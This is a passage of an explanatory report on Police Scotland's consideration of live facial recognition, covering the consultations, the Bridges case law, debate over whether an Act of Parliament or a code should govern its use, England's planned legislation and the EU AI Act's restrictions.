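Participants in the Scottish focus groups were not reassured. They pointed out that other research had found differences between ethnic groups, and they wanted any system tested before Police Scotland adopted it. Their concerns have some support from England, where Essex Police more recently halted its deployments until it could reduce the risks of bias and inaccuracy, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach*.

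The police reply that the software only suggests a match and an officer always makes the decision. This is a safeguard against wrongful arrest, but it is less help to someone an officer has already stopped and questioned in the street.

### Protest and public space

Critics also fear a "chilling effect", in which people avoid demonstrations, or public places generally, because they do not want the police to scan their faces. More accurate software would not solve this problem and might make it worse, since it would be better at identifying protesters.

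Police forces respond to such concerns by putting up signs, giving advance notice and quickly deleting images of faces that do not match the watchlist. The Home Office says that every deployment must be intelligence-led, targeted and limited in time and place. These limits make blanket surveillance less likely, but they may not reassure someone deciding whether to join a march. That person cannot see the watchlist or check that the system has deleted their image. The signs make the deployment transparent, but they also make people aware that cameras are scanning the crowd.

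None of the three Scottish uses involves protests. How much comfort this offers depends on whether the list stays at three.

### A decision to do what?

On 21 August 2025, chief officers told the SPA's board that they had decided to "move ahead with the future use of LFR", in the words of the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Police Scotland confirms intentions on future use of Live Facial Recognition* (2025). Some of the press took this as a decision to introduce the technology. Biometric Update's *Scottish police confirm live facial recognition plans* reported that Plastow had welcomed it.

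The plans the officers described to the board were more preliminary. They would use the Rights Based Pathway, the force's process for assessing new technology, and take time to understand LFR, its governance and its proportionality while continuing to engage with the public. In February 2026, the SPA's vice-chair said that no decision had been made and a business case and a consultation would come first (Biometric Update's *Police Scotland plans LFR business case*). The police would also have to draw up a code for LFR, with impact assessments, for the SPA to scrutinise.

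The two accounts are compatible if the August decision was to prepare a proposal, not to deploy LFR. That reading also fits the Scottish Police Authority's promise, on its *Live Facial Recognition* survey page, that separate public engagement would come before any decision. But "the future use of LFR" is an odd way to describe an open question, and reporters understandably thought the force had made up its mind.

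### A consultation about something else

Police Scotland consulted the public on its wider biometrics strategy from 8 January to 4 March 2026. It received 1,040 responses, 1,023 from members of the public and 17 from organisations. Among the public respondents, 83% agreed with the aim of "maximising technology", as did 12 of the 17 organisations. Amnesty International UK's *Consultation Response* (2026) opposed any deployment of live facial recognition in Scotland.

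The 83% does not measure support for LFR. The consultation page, Police Scotland's *Joint Biometrics Strategy 2025-30 Consultation* (2026), stated that the force was not yet seeking views on new facial matching technologies. Respondents had chosen to take part, and about three-quarters were 55 or older. Only six described themselves as African, Caribbean or Black, far too few to learn the views of the people to whom the NPL's lower-threshold results matter most. Officers held separate sessions with 45 young people, but 42 of them belonged to the force's youth volunteer groups.

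Police Scotland concluded from the responses that people worry much more about LFR than about other kinds of biometrics. It added an explanation of the different kinds of facial recognition to the strategy and renamed the aim "Safer Communities through Ethical Use of Technology". The strategy went to a Scottish Police Authority committee for approval on 6 August 2026.

### Football and the November demonstration

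After disorder at a Scottish Cup tie at Glasgow's Ibrox stadium in March 2026, the police inspectorate called for stronger measures to keep banned supporters out of matches and suggested facial recognition as one tool. Big Brother Watch objected that the chief inspector had no democratic right to treat live facial recognition as inevitable, and pointed out that the SNP, Scotland's governing party, had passed a conference resolution against it.

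Justice secretary Neil Gray raised the inspectorate's comments with Chief Constable Jo Farrell at a meeting in August. Farrell said that other UK forces already used LFR and that it could help identify high-risk individuals. According to the minutes, described by O'Sullivan (2026) in *Live facial recognition under ‘active consideration’ for football disorder*, Police Scotland was giving the matter "active consideration", and any proposal would need a clear business case and would go through the SPA.

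The three uses that Police Scotland put to the public did not include football grounds. The closest was large indoor events, but Ibrox is an open-air stadium, and the survey had no question about scanning tens of thousands of supporters on their way to a match. Keeping out people with banning orders is similar to keeping sex offenders out of an arena, so the extension is not outlandish. But the focus groups had warned about this kind of growth, and it came before the force had deployed any live facial recognition cameras.

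In June 2026, Gray told Plastow that Scottish policing bodies were at least two years from a workable business case, according to Computer Weekly. That would put the business case in mid-2028 at the earliest. William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner for England and Wales, told O'Sullivan (2026) in *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech* that he still expects that Police Scotland "will at some point deploy LFR".

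Police Scotland planned a demonstration of current LFR technology for November 2026, to inform any submission to the SPA. Force insiders described it to O'Sullivan as an "internal demo" with no impact on the public. By early December, no news outlet had reported that it had taken place. Such a demonstration could show officers how the equipment works and how well it performs with Scottish custody images, but not how many wanted people LFR would find on a Saturday night in Glasgow or whether passers-by would accept it.

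## Who should set the rules for live facial recognition

No Act of Parliament bans police use of LFR in Scotland or specifically authorises it. Police Scotland would rely on the general powers and duties of constables to prevent and detect crime, within the limits of human rights, equality and data protection law and the Code. Webster told O'Sullivan that "there is nothing to stop Police Scotland procuring the equipment and using it."

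Under the general law, police who interfere with someone's privacy need a sufficiently clear legal basis and must act proportionately. They can process biometric data to identify people only where strictly necessary, and they must consider how their practices affect people of different races, sexes and ages. But the law doesn't specify whether they may put a suspected shoplifter on a watchlist or park a camera van outside a mosque.

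### The Bridges judgment

The leading British case on those questions is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged two deployments in Cardiff, one in a shopping area before Christmas 2017 and one at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018.

He won. The court held that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was flawed as a result. It also found that the force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

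But the judges accepted that the interference with Bridges's own rights was proportionate. They did not rule that only an Act could fill the gaps, so clearer published policies might be enough. A later judicial review of the Metropolitan Police's use of LFR failed, as Computer Weekly noted.

*Bridges* is not binding in Scotland, but it would probably carry considerable weight with a Scottish court because the same right to private life and data protection statute apply in both countries. Scottish courts must also take account of *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Moscow police who had used facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester. The court required detailed rules and strong safeguards against arbitrary use.

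Live facial recognition in Scotland requires written rules on who may go on a watchlist, where the cameras may go and how the police will check for bias. People disagree about whether the police, the Commissioner or Parliament should write them, and about whether anyone should write such rules at all.

### The ministers' position

The Scottish Government would leave most of the rules for live facial recognition to the police. In June 2026 a spokesperson called the use of facial recognition "an operational matter for Police Scotland" (Gilmour, 2026, *Biometrics commissioner urges primary legislation on facial recognition in policing*). On this view, the chief constable decides how to use it, the SPA scrutinises the decision, and the general law and the Code set the limits.

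There is good reason to keep ministers out of operational decisions, because a politician who could choose where the cameras went could point them at opponents. That argument does not rule out Parliament setting limits on how the police use them. Parliament already legislates on when the police may take fingerprints and DNA, and this does not put it in charge of investigations.

In a letter to Plastow on 11 June 2026, justice secretary Neil Gray wrote that any commitment to consider primary legislation "at this stage" would be "premature", because Police Scotland was still considering the technology and the UK Government had not yet published its plans for England and Wales (Gray, 2026). He added that the 2020 Act had created a Code partly so that the rules could change quickly in response to new technology.

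Gray did not expect a business case or a decision until "2027-28 at the earliest". If he meant the financial year, that could be as early as April 2027, which is sooner than Computer Weekly's reading of his letter as a two-year wait. The earlier date matters because legislation is slow. The 2020 Act took nine months to pass, and its Code took effect more than two and a half years after that. If ministers wait for a business case before they start on a Bill, the police could be ready to use live facial recognition long before the new law is in force.

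### Plastow's position

Plastow wants Police Scotland to be able to use LFR, but only in limited circumstances and preferably under an Act. He thinks it could help against male violence towards women and girls, serious organised crime and known dangerous individuals. In the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Criminal Justice Committee* (2026), a letter to MSPs in March, he ranked the legal options. An Act of the Scottish Parliament would be the "gold standard", a revised Code with specific provisions on LFR would be silver, and reliance on common law alone, which he said was the position in England and Wales, would be bronze.

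His main argument is that elected members should debate and amend the rules, because LFR could turn ordinary people into what he called "digital suspects" and so change the relationship between citizen and state. He also thinks an Act would help the police. He told FutureScot in October 2025 that it could set clear boundaries around what counts as "strictly necessary", and he wrote to Gray in May 2026 that it would give the force legal certainty that people could not easily challenge in court.

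The last claim is a little optimistic. Courts can strike down an Act of the Scottish Parliament that breaches Convention rights, so a badly drafted Act would not protect the police for long.

Plastow's office has been less critical of the existing rules at other times. Its undated statement *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition* described Scotland as already having a "comprehensive legal framework" for police use of images. That is hard to reconcile with Plastow's remark to FutureScot that without an Act the police must rely on "a patchwork of other laws".

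The Home Office is funding 50 LFR vans for forces in England and Wales. He also warned MSPs that if Scotland denied its police the same capability when the chief constable thought it necessary, organised crime groups could move their activity north, and UK-wide work against trafficking and terrorism could suffer.

This is possible, but Plastow offered no evidence that criminals had moved to avoid the vans. A drug gang can avoid a marked van by taking another street. The argument about coordination is stronger, because a suspect wanted by English forces may well travel to Scotland. Neither argument shows that LFR would find such people more cheaply than other police work.

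### The opponents

In August 2025, after Police Scotland said it would continue its work on LFR, 14 rights and racial justice organisations called on it to abandon its plans immediately. They described the decision as "an alarming step towards a Scottish surveillance state" and warned of "racial injustice, creeping surveillance and democratic erosion", according to Big Brother Watch's *Rights and equalities groups condemn Police Scotland’s decision* (2025).

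Liz Thomson, then acting Scotland programme director at Amnesty International UK, went further that autumn, writing that "Amnesty wants to see a ban on this technology in Scotland and globally", as Biometric Update reported in *Amnesty International urges Scotland to ban live facial recognition for law enforcement*. She objected that the police would be monitoring people in bulk "without consent, and without reasonable suspicion". In March 2026, Amnesty International UK's *Amnesty International urges police to drop facial recognition plans* described the technology as inherently disproportionate and "incompatible" with Scotland's human rights obligations. If Amnesty is right, LFR would breach those obligations whether an Act or a code permitted it.

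The SNP's conference resolution of October 2025 opposes LFR unless the Scottish Parliament first passes primary legislation that complies with human rights law and follows the EU's restrictions (Claridge, 2025, *SNP pass resolution to oppose ‘authoritarian’ live facial recognition technology*). The resolution is not an outright ban, but its supporters criticised LFR in stronger terms than its wording. Erin Lux, who moved it, said LFR "effectively turns your face into a mandatory ID card". Stephanie Melnick, who seconded it, said that even if LFR worked perfectly, it would be the tool of "an authoritarian surveillance state".

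According to the Scottish Police Authority, many of the organisations that sent written submissions to the national conversation also argued that LFR needed primary legislation because the current framework was not a sufficient legal basis.

Plastow formally endorsed the SNP resolution in his May letter, so the campaign for an Act includes both supporters and opponents of LFR. They agree that Parliament should decide, but would probably disagree once a Bill was published.

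### Could the Code do the job?

Section 7(4) of the 2020 Act allows the Code to "make different provision for different purposes". Plastow reads this as allowing a section on LFR that sets conditions for its use. That section could specify, for example, who may go on a watchlist and who must approve a deployment. His draft revision already has a bias test, which would deal with one of the failings in *Bridges*. But a code can only restrict how the police use powers they already have, and nothing in the Act lets it create new ones.

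The Scottish Parliament would have to vote to approve a revised Code. Ministers would bring the Code into effect through regulations, which section 37(2) of the Act, as enacted, puts under the affirmative procedure. The *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020 Explanatory Notes* confirm that this applies to "any code". Plastow wrongly told MSPs in March that the regulations would come under the negative procedure, in which they become law unless Parliament objects, so no full vote would be required. Gray described the procedure correctly in his reply.

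The first Code went through an extra stage, in which Plastow had to lay a draft before Parliament and consider any comments he received within 60 days. Later versions skip this stage. The Scottish Government's *Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (2020) explains that revisions would probably "simply build on the foundations of what is already there". Rules for scanning crowds with live facial recognition would go well beyond that kind of revision.

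Even under the affirmative procedure, MSPs can only vote yes or no. The regulations they vote on set the date the Code takes effect, and the Code itself is a separate document that ministers lay alongside them. An MSP who supported most of the LFR rules but wanted judges to approve each deployment could not propose that as an amendment, as they could with a Bill. Compliance with the Code is a legal duty only because MSPs amended the Bill that became the 2020 Act.

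Parliament can debate a revised Code and reject it, but it cannot rewrite it. Gray therefore overstated his case when he wrote that the process offers "full parliamentary scrutiny, should the Parliament decide to exercise it", as did Plastow when he told Gray that it "would not be exposed to full Parliamentary debate".

There may also be two codes, because Police Scotland would have to write its own for LFR. Plastow warned that officers might not know which one to follow. He would prefer a single set of binding rules in the statutory Code. That seems sensible, particularly because a force that writes its own rules can usually relax them.

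Enforcement would fall to an office with three staff. Plastow expects that LFR without an Act would bring more complaints than he could handle. He has received only six so far, but with LFR anyone who walked past a camera could complain. An Act would not solve this problem unless it came with more funding.

Another difficulty is that the British Transport Police, which polices the railways, is outside Plastow's remit. Plastow wrote in his letter to Gray, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Live Facial Recognition (LFR) in UK Policing* (2026), that the Home Office was making LFR available to UK bodies that operate in Scotland, including this force. LFR could therefore be introduced at a Scottish railway station before Police Scotland had made any decision about it. The Act Plastow asked Gray for would leave the same gap because it would cover only Police Scotland.

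Webster, the Code's bluntest critic, told O'Sullivan in November 2026 that using the Code for LFR was "a fall-back measure, a poor substitute for primary legislation", and that Scotland was in a "perilous position". Without an Act, he said, Police Scotland would decide for itself what counted as necessary and proportionate. Courts could overrule the force, as the *Bridges* judges did in Wales, but only after it had scanned people and one of them had sued.

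He also said it was "still to be determined" whether LFR would fall under the Code. Plastow has the better argument on this point, because the Act's definition of biometric data expressly includes photographs and recordings.

Webster is right about the equivalent English rules. The Home Secretary issues the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice for England and Wales under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, police forces must have regard to it, and its 2021 revision deals with their use of LFR. Webster told O'Sullivan that the code covers LFR and had "proven to be a platform for LFR use", while Plastow told MSPs that it was non-statutory and "does not cater for LFR by the police". The duty to have regard to the code is still weaker than the Scottish duty to comply. Plastow's silver option may therefore be better than his bronze one, but by less than he suggested.

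### England and Wales decide to legislate

Police in London first used live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016. For years the Home Office maintained that the existing law was comprehensive, but by December 2025, when it opened a consultation, it was calling it a patchwork. According to Computer Weekly, the Home Office admitted that an ordinary person would have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and a range of documents from individual forces to understand why the police were scanning faces on the local high street.

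On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police use must be intelligence-led and proportionate, and officers must believe that wanted people could be in the area. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, sex and race. A statutory code would set the detailed standards, and a new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules. The Home Office's formal response to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), added that the framework would include specific powers for the bodies authorised to use such technologies.

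None of this is law yet. On 17 November Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was still waiting for ministers to lay the Police Reform Bill before the UK Parliament. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plan but asked how necessity and proportionality would be measured, whether the watchdog would have enough money, and which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code. An Act that left all the difficult questions to a code would improve little on what Scotland already has.

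At present each police force decides for itself whether to use fixed cameras or to check on registered sex offenders with live facial recognition, but Parliament could make those decisions instead. The Home Office gives examples of both uses. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching orders or notification requirements. People will disagree about whether the other 79 stops were a reasonable way to supervise dangerous men or an intrusion on people who were doing nothing wrong. In Croydon, south London, police tried fixed cameras instead of vans, made 173 arrests in about six months and reported a 10.5% fall in crime. The fall may have had other causes, and the Home Office gave no figure for similar areas without cameras.

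Plastow and Webster both say the new law will apply to England and Wales. But the consultation's proposals also covered "reserved matters across the United Kingdom", according to Digital Policy Alert's *UK Government opened consultation on legal framework*. Only Westminster can legislate on reserved matters, such as immigration. The Westminster law could therefore cover some use of facial recognition in Scotland even if the Scottish Parliament never passes its own.

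### The EU's stricter model

The SNP resolution points instead to the EU, where Article 5 of the Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with narrow exceptions. They may use it where strictly necessary to find missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life or safety. They may also use it to look for suspects and convicted offenders, but only for listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

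A court or an independent administrative authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an urgent case the police may start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. Each country must pass its own rules before its police can use the exceptions.

Plastow's summary for MSPs mentioned "specific suspects" but left out the list of crimes and the four-year threshold, which make a large practical difference. Under the EU's rules, Police Scotland could probably use LFR to look for a missing child at a station. It could look for a rape suspect in a town centre at night, but not scan the crowd simply to deter harassment. At a concert it could look for a terrorism suspect, but probably not for someone whose only offence was breaching bail conditions. It almost certainly could not look for football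 supporters with banning orders. The SNP resolution, taken literally, would therefore rule out much of what Police Scotland has discussed.

EU law does not bind Scotland, and Statewatch, a civil liberties group critical of LFR, advised the UK Government against copying the EU's safeguards. Its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* called them "at best vague and at worst circumventable". Even so, the EU's requirement for outside approval is much stronger than anything in the Scottish Code, under which the police can approve their own deployments.

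### The cameras already in public places

Scotland's national strategy for public space CCTV dates from 2011, when cameras mostly recorded footage for someone to watch later. AI software can now search that footage for a particular object, and live facial recognition can be added to a camera network. Liang (2026) reported in *Scotland’s biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy* that Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, called for a new strategy in September 2026. In an article of his own, Plastow wanted government thinking on public surveillance to move "from ambivalence to assurance". He argued for more capable surveillance as well as stronger oversight, citing falling police numbers, tight budgets and the early release of prisoners as reasons to make better use of cameras.

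Police Scotland is already seeking to trial one such system, the AI video search tool BriefCam, for three months on cameras covering the Marischal College building in central Aberdeen. An officer looking for a red van, for example, could use it to search hours of recorded footage instead of watching it all. The software would search recordings for objects rather than faces, so this would not be LFR.

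BriefCam can also recognise faces, but Police Scotland chose to exclude that function from its proposal. No Act requires the exclusion, and the force could propose to lift it without asking Parliament.
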